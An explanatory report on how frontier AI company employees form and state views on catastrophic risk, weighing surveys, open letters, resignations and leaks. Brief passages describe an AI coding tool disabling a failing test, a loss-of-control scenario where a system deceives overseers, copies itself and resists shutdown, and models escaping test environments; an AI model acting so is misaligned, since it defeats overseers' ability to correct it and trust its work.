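# How AI lab employees form views on risk and what shifts them

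## Who works at frontier AI companies, and how can outsiders learn what they think?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the computing power of five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI. Employees of frontier companies work with new models before the public does, and many own shares in the business. Some have said publicly that the technology could kill everyone. Legislators, investors and the public would like to know how many other employees agree, but they have mostly indirect ways of finding out.

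### The workforce

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), citing a Financial Times story based on two unnamed sources. Woo's *Google DeepMind* (2025) gives an older figure of 5,600 for that company, up from 2,500 two years earlier.

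These totals are not directly comparable because DeepMind is part of Google. According to the notes in Epoch AI's company database, many OpenAI employees do support work, and Google employees who do similar work may not be counted as AI staff. DeepMind's 5,600 employees probably include far more researchers than Anthropic's 5,300.

Capabilities researchers make the models more able. Safety researchers study how models could cause harm and how to prevent it. Security staff guard the companies' systems, and above all the trained models, against theft and intrusion. Product engineers build the chatbots and coding tools that customers use, and sales staff find the customers. Sales is where the hiring has gone lately. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the vacancies listed in early March 2026 and found that sales and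 related jobs made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year before. Research made up 12% and 7%. (Vacancies are a poor guide to who already works somewhere, as they warn: one listing might yield ten hires or none.)

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical jobs have become a smaller share of the company's hiring as AI agents take on more of the work, and that hiring managers now value judgement and autonomy more. Safety specialists remain in demand. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes an OpenAI vacancy for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, with a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000.

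Most of these people joined recently. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been at the company for about nine months (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, 2026). This is an outsider's estimate and could be well off. If it is about right, half the staff in November 2026 had joined since about February, and the views of Anthropic employees in 2025 were those of a largely different group.

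### The dangers in dispute

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which someone with bad intentions gets help from an obedient model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that biological attacks worry him most. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Axios, he thought an attack was unlikely to come as soon as it became widely possible, but he saw a serious risk of a major one over a few years, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more".

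Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, even if no one meant any harm. In a mild case, a coding tool might disable a failing test when its user wanted the bug fixed, and someone notices and corrects it. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop the system. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the usual scenario, in which a system is autonomous enough to deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist a shutdown.

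Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little human work. Critics mainly fear that it would speed up development, so that each generation of models could arrive before anyone had understood the last. It is also a commercial goal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of its business plan. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that on the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement.

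An employee can worry about one of these risks and not another. A biosecurity specialist may worry deeply about misuse and consider loss of control far-fetched, while a colleague in alignment research (the study of how to prevent misalignment) thinks the reverse. Asking whether staff are "worried about AI risk" combines the two concerns.

### What a personal probability of catastrophe means

People in the field often express their worry as p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe. This number is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases to compute it from. Axios notes that inside a lab, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders tend to read it like an aircraft's failure rate.

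Similar-looking estimates of AI risk can refer to different outcomes and timeframes. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, usually quoted without a timeframe. Amodei gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most of humanity survives. Someone who expects a terrible but survivable catastrophe and thinks extinction very unlikely could give Amodei's estimate and reject Hubinger's without contradiction.

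The meaning of a risk estimate depends as much on its deadline as on the outcome it describes. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is a constant h, the chance of at least one catastrophe within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Someone who says 10% and means the next ten years is implying a yearly risk of about 1.05%, while someone who means the next hundred years is implying about 0.105%, a tenth as much. Over thirty years, the first person's yearly risk would compound to about 27%. A constant risk is a crude assumption, because most people who worry about this expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of much more capable systems, but it shows how far apart two people quoting "10%" can be.

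Some statements are also conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" he expects them to lose control of it permanently. That statement doesn't include how likely he thinks people are to build it that way. If someone thought there was a 25% chance of people taking that path, and an 80% chance of losing control if they did, the path would add 20 percentage points to their overall estimate. A journalist could accurately attribute either 80% or 20% to that person.

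### Three reasons why a workforce may hold a view

Even if a reliable survey found that most of a company's staff thought catastrophe likely, or that most thought it unlikely, there would be three competing explanations for the result. How seriously an outsider should take the result depends heavily on which explanation is right.

One explanation for employees' views on risk is selection, meaning who joins and who leaves. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, chiefly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, and Nolan reports that most of its early recruits came from the AI safety community. Many belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose followers came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Such recruits were already worried about AI before they joined.

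Selection can also shift a company's average opinion without anyone changing their mind. If a hypothetical firm of 1,000 people, 600 of whom fear loss of control, hires 4,000 more, of whom 800 share the fear, the worried share falls from 60% to 28%. Departures can shift the average too, especially when they are high relative to hiring. At DeepMind, hires of research and advanced engineering staff outnumbered exits by about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 but by only about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026, according to data that Fortune (2026) published.

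Employees' opinions would be most valuable if they changed because of learning on the job, since they would then carry information that outsiders lack. Staff run the tests, watch models fail or misbehave, and know which safeguards exist only on paper. Following the same people over time would show whether this experience changes their views. Wilmers and colleagues did this for productivity, comparing each Anthropic employee's output before and after the person adopted new AI tools. Applying the same design to opinions about risk would separate changes due to learning from changes due to turnover.

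The third explanation is incentives. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that OpenAI's British arm employed an average of 110 people that year at a total cost of £258 million, mostly salaries and share awards. A few very large awards could have raised the average cost per person. Someone with that much at stake has a reason to conclude that the work is safe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one would like to be true. If it affects employees' views on risk, their concern should fall as their stake grows, and perhaps return after they sell.

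In practice, the three are hard to separate. DeepMind employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for companies about to go public because they hoped the shares would make them rich. These people move for money, but they change the company they join through selection, because they differ from those who joined when it was small and its staff were worried about risk.

### What people believe and what they say

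All three explanations concern the held view, meaning what a person believes about risk. Outsiders can observe only the stated view, meaning what the person says. Whether people say what they believe depends on other things, such as a contract, a manager in the room, fear of embarrassing colleagues, or whether they tend to post at all. Employees can therefore be frightened but say nothing. Pay can also keep an employee quiet about a fear without reducing it.

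In the simplest case, an engineer privately puts the chance of disaster at 15% but tells the team meeting that the launch plan looks fine. Real cases are hard to document because unstated beliefs leave no record. The nearest public example is a contrast between statements made to different audiences. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote of himself and his colleagues that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Anthropic's prospectus, which became public the following month, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz read it closely, found that it treated the subject briefly and in the passive voice, and judged that the company was downplaying the danger quite a lot.

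Lawyers shape such a document, and before it appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how law firms would word the extinction risk. Hubinger's post is also a public statement, and some readers took it for marketing. The contrast shows that what people at one company say about extinction varies with the audience, but it doesn't show how many of them believe it.

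### Ranking the evidence

Surveys are the most useful source for learning what a workforce as a whole believes, followed by signatures on open letters, resignations, leaks to reporters, and court and company documents. The order would change for other questions.

**Surveys** are the only one of the five that can estimate a proportion, because they put the same question to everyone, including people who are not worried. The companies have the best access. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people in depth, but about how AI had changed their work rather than about risk. Employees surveyed by their employer may wonder who will read their replies. The bigger problem is non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who don't. If 300 out of 1,000 employees reply and 60% of those who reply are worried, the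 figure for the whole company could in principle be anything from 18% to 88%.

Signature counts on open letters such as Pacing the Frontier give the minimum number of people who were willing to put their names to the text. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that more than 580 Google employees signed a letter in 2026 asking the company to reconsider a deal that let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. They made up less than 1% of Google's workforce of well over 100,000. If they had all worked at DeepMind, they would have been about a tenth of the lab. Neither percentage measures the views of the people who didn't sign, who may have disagreed, been afraid, or never seen the letter.

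**Resignations** are good evidence of how strongly one person feels, because leaving requires a sacrifice. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 accusing the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives", and there is little reason to doubt that he meant it. But people leave for many reasons. Alex Turner, of DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June 2026 over the Pentagon contract, after months of objecting internally. The same month, Noam Shazeer, who co-led DeepMind's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Many exits from a safety team or a famous lab therefore don't reflect a loss of confidence in how the lab handles catastrophic risk. And colleagues who share a leaver's fears may stay because of them, believing they can do more from inside.

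**Leaks to reporters** can reveal events that no survey would ask about, from people who would never sign anything, but the number of sources is tiny. Nolan's account of discontent at DeepMind draws on three current employees and one former one, and a Google spokesperson disputed parts of it. Her article on Anthropic's culture relies on three former employees and two people familiar with the company. Such sources choose to come forward, often because they are unhappy, and the reporter then chooses among them. Several independent accounts of the same meeting are good evidence that it happened, but little evidence of what the other few thousand employees thought of it.

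**Court and company documents** are the most useful source for facts about money and power but the least useful for beliefs. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for instance, shows on its cover that employees other than the founders will receive a special class of shares with votes on a few matters and no economic rights. The facts in such a filing are dependable because securities law punishes false statements, but the prose about risk is partly there to protect the company from being sued. Old emails and messages that a lawsuit forces a company to hand over are an exception. Their writers did not expect strangers to read them, so they can come closer to what a person believes than anything that person says in public. But they tend to cover only a handful of executives, and each side's lawyers choose which ones to put before the court.

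## What do surveys say about employees' views?

In August 2026, Anthropic polled its staff about what AI will be able to do and how it will change the economy, and 1,334 employees responded. The published results don't show whether those who expect AI to make Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 look forward to it or dread it. Other researchers have asked about danger, but they either reached few employees at frontier companies or recruited them in ways that can't support a percentage for the whole staff. None of these studies establishes what share of any frontier company's staff thinks a catastrophe is likely.

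### Anthropic's poll of its own staff

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. They wanted to know why forecasts of AI's economic effects differ so widely. People might disagree about how fast the technology will improve or how fast workplaces will adopt it. Anthropic's staff were a useful comparison group because they build and use frontier models every day.

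The company ran the staff poll internally from 9 to 12 August and included every department, according to a Korean-language summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the public through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the US adult population. The staff answers are unweighted, so if engineers were more likely to reply than sales staff, the results lean towards engineers' views.

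The main results, from Sacher and colleagues and from Park's summary, were these:

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% (those with jobs) |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | over half | 5% (those with jobs) |
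| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

The Nobel question came from a list of eight tasks, starting with everyday emails. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional, whether or not employers would use it that way. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about the next four years.

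The published gap may be slightly too small. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those replies out of the percentages. Counting them as people who don't expect a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. When Morning Consult asked a new sample of the public in September, the figure had risen from 39% to 44%.

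Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to calculate the growth rate implied by each person's answers. Nobody in either group gave a growth forecast. The public version of the model, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, includes an "extreme" scenario in which growth reaches 15% a year, which would probably require recursive self-improvement. The median employee's answers imply even faster growth. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

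The questionnaire covered five subjects: what AI can do, how widely people will use it, how far it will work unsupervised, how much time it will save, and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs. It didn't cover catastrophe, so these results don't measure alarm. Anthropic lists "possible catastrophic risks" among the things the model leaves out. An employee who expects a boom until 2030 and human extinction in 2031 could give the same answers as a colleague who expects the same boom and no catastrophe, and the model would produce the same growth rate from both.

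Even within economics, people's beliefs about AI capability are a poor guide to their beliefs about its consequences. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues compared academic economists, employees at AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. The study found that the experts' disagreements about economic effects came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and less from different views of the pace of progress. The same is probably true of disagreements about catastrophe, since there is much less history to argue from.

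### How much the missing replies could matter

Nolan reported that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees in November. Using 5,000 as an estimate for August, the 1,334 people who answered were about 27% of the company. If 91% of them expected a Nobel-level discovery, that is about 1,214 people. The views of the other roughly 3,700 employees are unknown.

Depending on the views of the employees who didn't reply, the share of the whole company that expected a Nobel-level discovery could be anywhere from about 24% (1,214 out of 5,000, if none of them expected one) to about 98% (4,880 out of 5,000, if all of them did). The usual margin of error for a sample this size, about 1.5 percentage points either way, doesn't cover this uncertainty because it applies only when chance alone determines who replies.

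The true figure is probably well inside those limits, and much nearer the top. About 27% of staff replied, and 91% of them hold the view. For the company-wide figure to fall below half, fewer than about 35% of non-respondents would have to hold it. That would make them less optimistic about AI's abilities than the American public, even though they work at Anthropic and use its models. If 70% of them hold it, which is more believable, the company-wide figure is about 76%. Many people ignore a four-day poll in August because they are busy or on holiday, which has little to do with their views on AI and Nobel prizes.

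The same reassurance wouldn't apply to a question about catastrophe. An employee frightened by the company's work might answer eagerly, or might keep quiet because the employer is running the poll. One who finds the subject silly might not bother to reply. In each case, the employee's view affects whether they respond, so a 27% response rate could make the results badly misleading, and it would be hard to guess in which direction.

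### What AI researchers in general worry about

Surveys of the wider research field do include questions about danger. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between 2020 and early 2024 to take a survey. It included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the 3,718 replies (around 126 people) mentioned existential risk. More mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

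The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the replies, because "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. Combining all three gives at most 8.4%, still a small minority, since one reply could count in up to three categories. On a separate question, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

Non-response is a bigger problem in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey than in Anthropic's poll. They give a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, but 3.7% of those invited answered the open question. They acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical of the field. The answers date from June and July 2024, before two years of very fast progress.

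This survey's main limitation as evidence of frontier staff's views is that few respondents can have worked at the five leading developers. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The other 23%, roughly 980 people, worked in industry or government, and "industry" covers any firm whose employees post AI papers.

O'Donovan and colleagues tested whether researchers in firms differed from other researchers. Those in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. In the open question, they more often named hype (7% compared with 4%) and jobs (9% compared with 7%), and almost none named the environment. The survey has no separate figures for existential risk by sector, so it doesn't show whether industry researchers fear it more or less than academics do.

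About half of the researchers thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was inevitable. Of those who did, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting powerful AI therefore went with more enthusiasm as well as somewhat more fear, so the 91% in Anthropic's poll is weak evidence of dread.

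### Why open and closed questions give different pictures

Researchers look far more worried when the survey question names the risk. For *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and asked how likely outcomes as bad as human extinction were. Between 38% and 51% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

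The two surveys don't contradict each other. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but 36 of those 40 are more bothered by misinformation or their students' job prospects, because those harms are already happening or seem far more certain. We would count 40 worried people with the closed question and 4 with the open one. The closed question measures how likely people think extinction is, while the open one records only the one concern that they think of first and choose over the others, so it misses their second-greatest fear, however strong.

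O'Donovan and colleagues object to the closed approach because they think asking researchers for a probability treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. Their objection has some merit, since a researcher who has never thought about extinction will still write down a number if the form requires one.

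A survey needs a closed question to find out how many employees think there is a serious risk of disaster. Someone asked an open question about their main worry might not mention a disaster, even if they think it has a 5% chance of happening. It makes sense to ask employees of a frontier company both questions, with the open one first so that the closed one doesn't suggest an answer. The closed question would need to specify an outcome and a deadline, and include a "don't know" option.

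### Asking lab employees about danger

In a 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Jonas Schuett and colleagues wrote to 92 leading experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The respondents rated 50 statements about what labs developing AGI should do, and on average they agreed with all of them. About 98% agreed that labs should assess a model's risks before releasing it and let outsiders audit it. Respondents from the labs agreed more strongly on average than those from universities and civil society.

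The lab employees' support for these duties is somewhat surprising, but it is little evidence of how dangerous they thought the work was. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can support an audit as firmly as someone who puts it at 50%. The researchers also picked the 92 people for their expertise, so the lab respondents probably already worked on safety and policy.

Interviews can get closer than surveys to what people fear. The consultancy Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, for a report the US State Department commissioned. Perrigo (2024) describes what some of them said in private in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. One thought their lab had a "lax approach to safety" because it didn't want to slow down. Another said their lab expected AGI soon but lacked the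 means to contain it. Many technical staff thought security was too weak to stop a determined attacker from stealing the models. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming its safety tests.

These claims are specific, and an investigator could check several of them. But the interviews are weak evidence of how common such fears are. The 200 experts include an unstated number of lab employees, and the report names neither the individuals nor their companies. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted their employers would avoid catastrophe. A project with that reputation attracts people with doubts, and colleagues who thought the risks were under control had much less reason to talk to Gladstone.

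Harris also said that many of the people who confided in his team were weighing whether to go public, and expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. If so, some employees state milder views than they hold, which is a reason to ask them anonymously.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, designed a survey for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It developed the questions with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved them. The core questionnaire takes about five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works, and AIWI recommends using a personal device on a private network.

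Anonymity makes it hard to keep impostors out, so AIWI recruits through channels where it has some idea who people are, includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and looks for contradictory or suspicious replies afterwards. It also monitors metadata on how people complete the form, which seems to conflict with its promise of "no metadata collection", and a nervous employee might well notice this.

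The questions in AIWI's survey cover which concerns employees know of, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for raising them. AIWI plans to publish a report. The findings could help show whether staff trust those channels, but not what percentage of a company's staff do, because any eligible employee can volunteer and people with something to report have the most reason to take part. The findings also wouldn't show how likely staff think a catastrophe is unless AIWI added a question about it, since an employee can know of a badly handled complaint and still dismiss the risk of extinction.

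### Are senior staff more worried?

After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the people with the best information are the most concerned, and outsiders should probably take the danger more seriously.

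Marks gave no figures. He is well placed to hear what senior colleagues think, but he works on safety and signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, so the senior people he talks to may be unusually worried. Harris made a similar-sounding claim to Perrigo, that those who track the risks most closely are often the most concerned. But that claim is about what people work on rather than their rank, and a junior safety researcher may follow the risks more closely than a vice-president of sales.

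The pattern could also exist even if seniority had no effect on anyone's opinion. Suppose a company has 500 early employees, 60% of them worried about extinction, and 4,500 later ones, 20% of them worried. Half of the early employees have risen to senior jobs, compared with 5% of the later ones, and within each group senior and junior people are equally worried. Across the company, 41% of senior staff would be worried, compared with 22% of junior staff. Marks would be correct about the pattern, but it would exist because the early recruits were more worried when they arrived and more of them had risen to senior jobs.

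Testing his claim would take a survey of employees chosen at random from the full staff list, including sales and support. An outside body would hold the replies so that managers never see them. Respondents would estimate the probability of a defined outcome by a defined date. The survey would also record each person's grade, department, joining date and whether they have access to unreleased models. About 100 replies from each level would be enough to detect a gap as large as 41% against 22% roughly four times out of five, provided that most of those invited answered.

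A useful survey would compare senior and junior employees who joined in the same year and work in the same department. If the gap in their views disappears, selection explains it. If the gap remains, and is widest between people who have seen unreleased models and people who haven't, inside information becomes a more likely cause. Surveying the same employees again a year later, after some had been promoted or gained access to new models, would be even better.

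## What do employees' open letters show?

No one has surveyed the whole staff of a frontier company about catastrophe, but more than a thousand employees have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), a public statement that AI could soon move too fast to control. It is by far the largest employee letter about that danger. The signatures show that people at the top of several companies share this worry and that many staff will admit to it in public. They are poor evidence of how common the worry is, because most employees didn't sign and people with very different views of the risk could agree with the wording.

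### What the signers asked for

In a single sentence, the signers ask the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Two short paragraphs before that sentence give their reasons. Leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which would be a large step towards recursive self-improvement. Progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

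The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down now. Their sentence doesn't commit any company to anything, specify what the tools would be or when governments should use them, or include the word "extinction". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

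The organisers seem to have chosen this soft wording to attract signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the word "pace", which sounds milder than "pause" or "shutdown", and thinks asking for an option to "stop" would have lost a lot of people. He also reproduces a harsher review by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called the text "softpedaling" and singled out the phrase "address emerging risks". Soares suspected that the public would take this to mean models that sometimes break out of a test environment, while the signers meant machines that could replace humanity.

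If Soares is right about the phrase, it limits what anyone can infer from a signature. More people will sign a milder text, but each signature is then weaker evidence of what the signer believes.

### How many signed at each company

On the evening of 28 July the website listed 1,134 signatories, 867 by name and 267 anonymously, according to a copy posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The other 18 came mostly from smaller AI firms such as Thinking Machines. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

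The total kept rising for a few days. It was 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development* on 2 August. By October, OpenAI's share of the list had reached 394, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

Converting these counts to percentages requires headcounts, and the available ones differ. Mowshowitz quotes figures from Andrew Trask, who took his headcounts from LinkedIn on the day of publication. The table compares those with the reported headcounts given earlier, which date from September 2026 for Anthropic, March 2026 for OpenAI and 2025 for DeepMind.

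| | Signatures on 28 July | Share of reported headcount | Share of LinkedIn headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 10.1% of 5,300 | 9.6% of 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 7.3% of 4,500 | 3.2% of 10,473 |
| Google | 191 | 3.4% of 5,600 (DeepMind only) | 1.9% of 10,219 (DeepMind only) |

Anthropic had the largest share of employees sign, whichever headcount one uses. OpenAI's share is much less certain. The March headcount is too low for July because the company was hiring quickly. LinkedIn's is probably too high, since it exceeds the 8,000 employees OpenAI planned to have by December, and some people who list OpenAI on their profiles may be contractors or former employees. If OpenAI had about 6,000 employees in July, 5.5% of them signed.

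Both of Google's percentages in the table are too high for DeepMind, because everyone is listed under "Google". The signers include a security chief for media customers at Google Cloud and many software engineers who don't name a team. The right denominator for the 191 signers is therefore the whole company, which had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025 according to Lee (2026). That gives 0.1%, which is not very informative, since most of those employees have nothing to do with frontier models. A fair figure for DeepMind would need the number of signers who work there. If half of the 191 do, they make up 1.7% of DeepMind's reported headcount.

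OpenAI ranks above Google under most of these choices. The order reverses only if someone assigns all 191 signers to DeepMind, divides by the lab's smaller headcount, and uses LinkedIn's large headcount for OpenAI. Meta has the same problem as Google. Its 62 signers include a network engineer and a content producer. Meta employs tens of thousands of people, so the signers are a small fraction of 1% of its staff.

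Senior people signed at a higher rate than these averages suggest. The first-day signatories included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta's chief scientist. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had signed by 30 July. This fits Samuel Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority, but it isn't a test of that claim. Mowshowitz's impression was that the organisers had concentrated on the best-known employees, and a chief scientist's signature was more useful to them than a recruiter's.

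### The reasons they gave

By the evening of 28 July, 70 signers had also left public comments, which reveal more about their beliefs than the signatures do. In a rough count by main reason, about 14 commenters cited the speed of progress and about 14 cited competition. Around seven mainly wanted an option that they thought the world might never need, and three were chiefly worried about concentrated power. The remaining 30 or so described the danger in general terms or called for care and cooperation. Many gave more than one reason, so another reader would classify some of the comments differently.

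The comments about **speed** often draw on the writer's own work. Nicholas Joseph leads Anthropic's pretraining, which produces the base models behind Claude. He wrote that the models do more of that work every month, including designing experiments and analysing results, and that he didn't know where this would level off. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, described safety teams rushing to prevent new risks every few months and expected them to face a problem that needs more time.

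Those who wrote about **competition** mostly thought their companies would like to be more careful than the market allows. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt competition was pushing all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. His colleague Swante Scholz worried that Google itself was intensifying the race. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily and saw an arms race with China as the bigger threat.

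Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, made the fullest case for keeping deliberate pacing in reserve. She thought it could do more harm than good and might never be necessary, but that governments can't design it safely in the middle of a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power over AI in a few hands. He signed because he thought a hurried mechanism would be worse than one that people had time to design. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the strongest systems out of sight.

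Some of the signers disagree about how dangerous AI development is and whether to slow it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote, "I don't believe the pace of current AI capabilities development is yet dangerous". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager there, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Luke Bennett, also of Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", but Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to "maintain its edge in AI" and not slow while competitors advanced.

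All four support preparing a way to slow down, but Hadfield does not fear the technology, at least for now. Only 6% of the signers commented, and people with strong feelings are more likely to comment, so the other 94% may hold milder views on average.

### When the chief executive signs too

Employee letters usually oppose management, but Anthropic's chief executive signed this one and the company announced its support. OpenAI endorsed the text too, although Sam Altman's name wasn't on the first day's list. He said in a podcast interview the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to ABC30's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report.

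Employees risk less by signing a letter that management supports. At Anthropic, an employee who signed was agreeing with the boss, so the signature is little evidence of courage, and a few people may have signed mainly to fit in. Meta declined to comment on the letter, and on the day its chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reports in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A signature from Meta is therefore probably better evidence of a firmly held view than one from Anthropic, though far fewer Meta employees signed.

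Anonymity rates may not be a good measure of how risky signing felt. About a third of Google's signers withheld their names, compared with about a quarter at Anthropic and a sixth at OpenAI and Meta. If fear of the employer were the main reason, Anthropic should have had the lowest rate and Meta one of the highest. Some people probably just didn't want strangers to find their names on a political petition, and the most frightened employees may not have signed at all. Hostile management can still have a large effect on anonymity. When more than 1,000 Amazon employees warned their chief executive in late 2025 about the damage AI could do, the signers were unnamed, according to *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025).

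Corporate support also made outsiders suspicious. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, told the signers' companies that they "could just stop". Other critics quoted by The Next Web saw established firms trying to shut out competitors through regulation. The usual reply to Sinofsky is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it this way. Each company would accept a slowdown that bound everyone, but a company that stopped alone would lose its position. This is a fair answer to the demand for a complete halt, but a weaker excuse for not taking smaller steps. In his comment on the letter, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, urged labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

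Suspicions about the signers' motives are harder to settle. O'Callahan (2026), who signed as a Google engineer, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he did so because he agreed with the statement. He knew some of the other signers and believed they were sincere. His judgment of the people he knew is believable, but he can't vouch for a thousand strangers.

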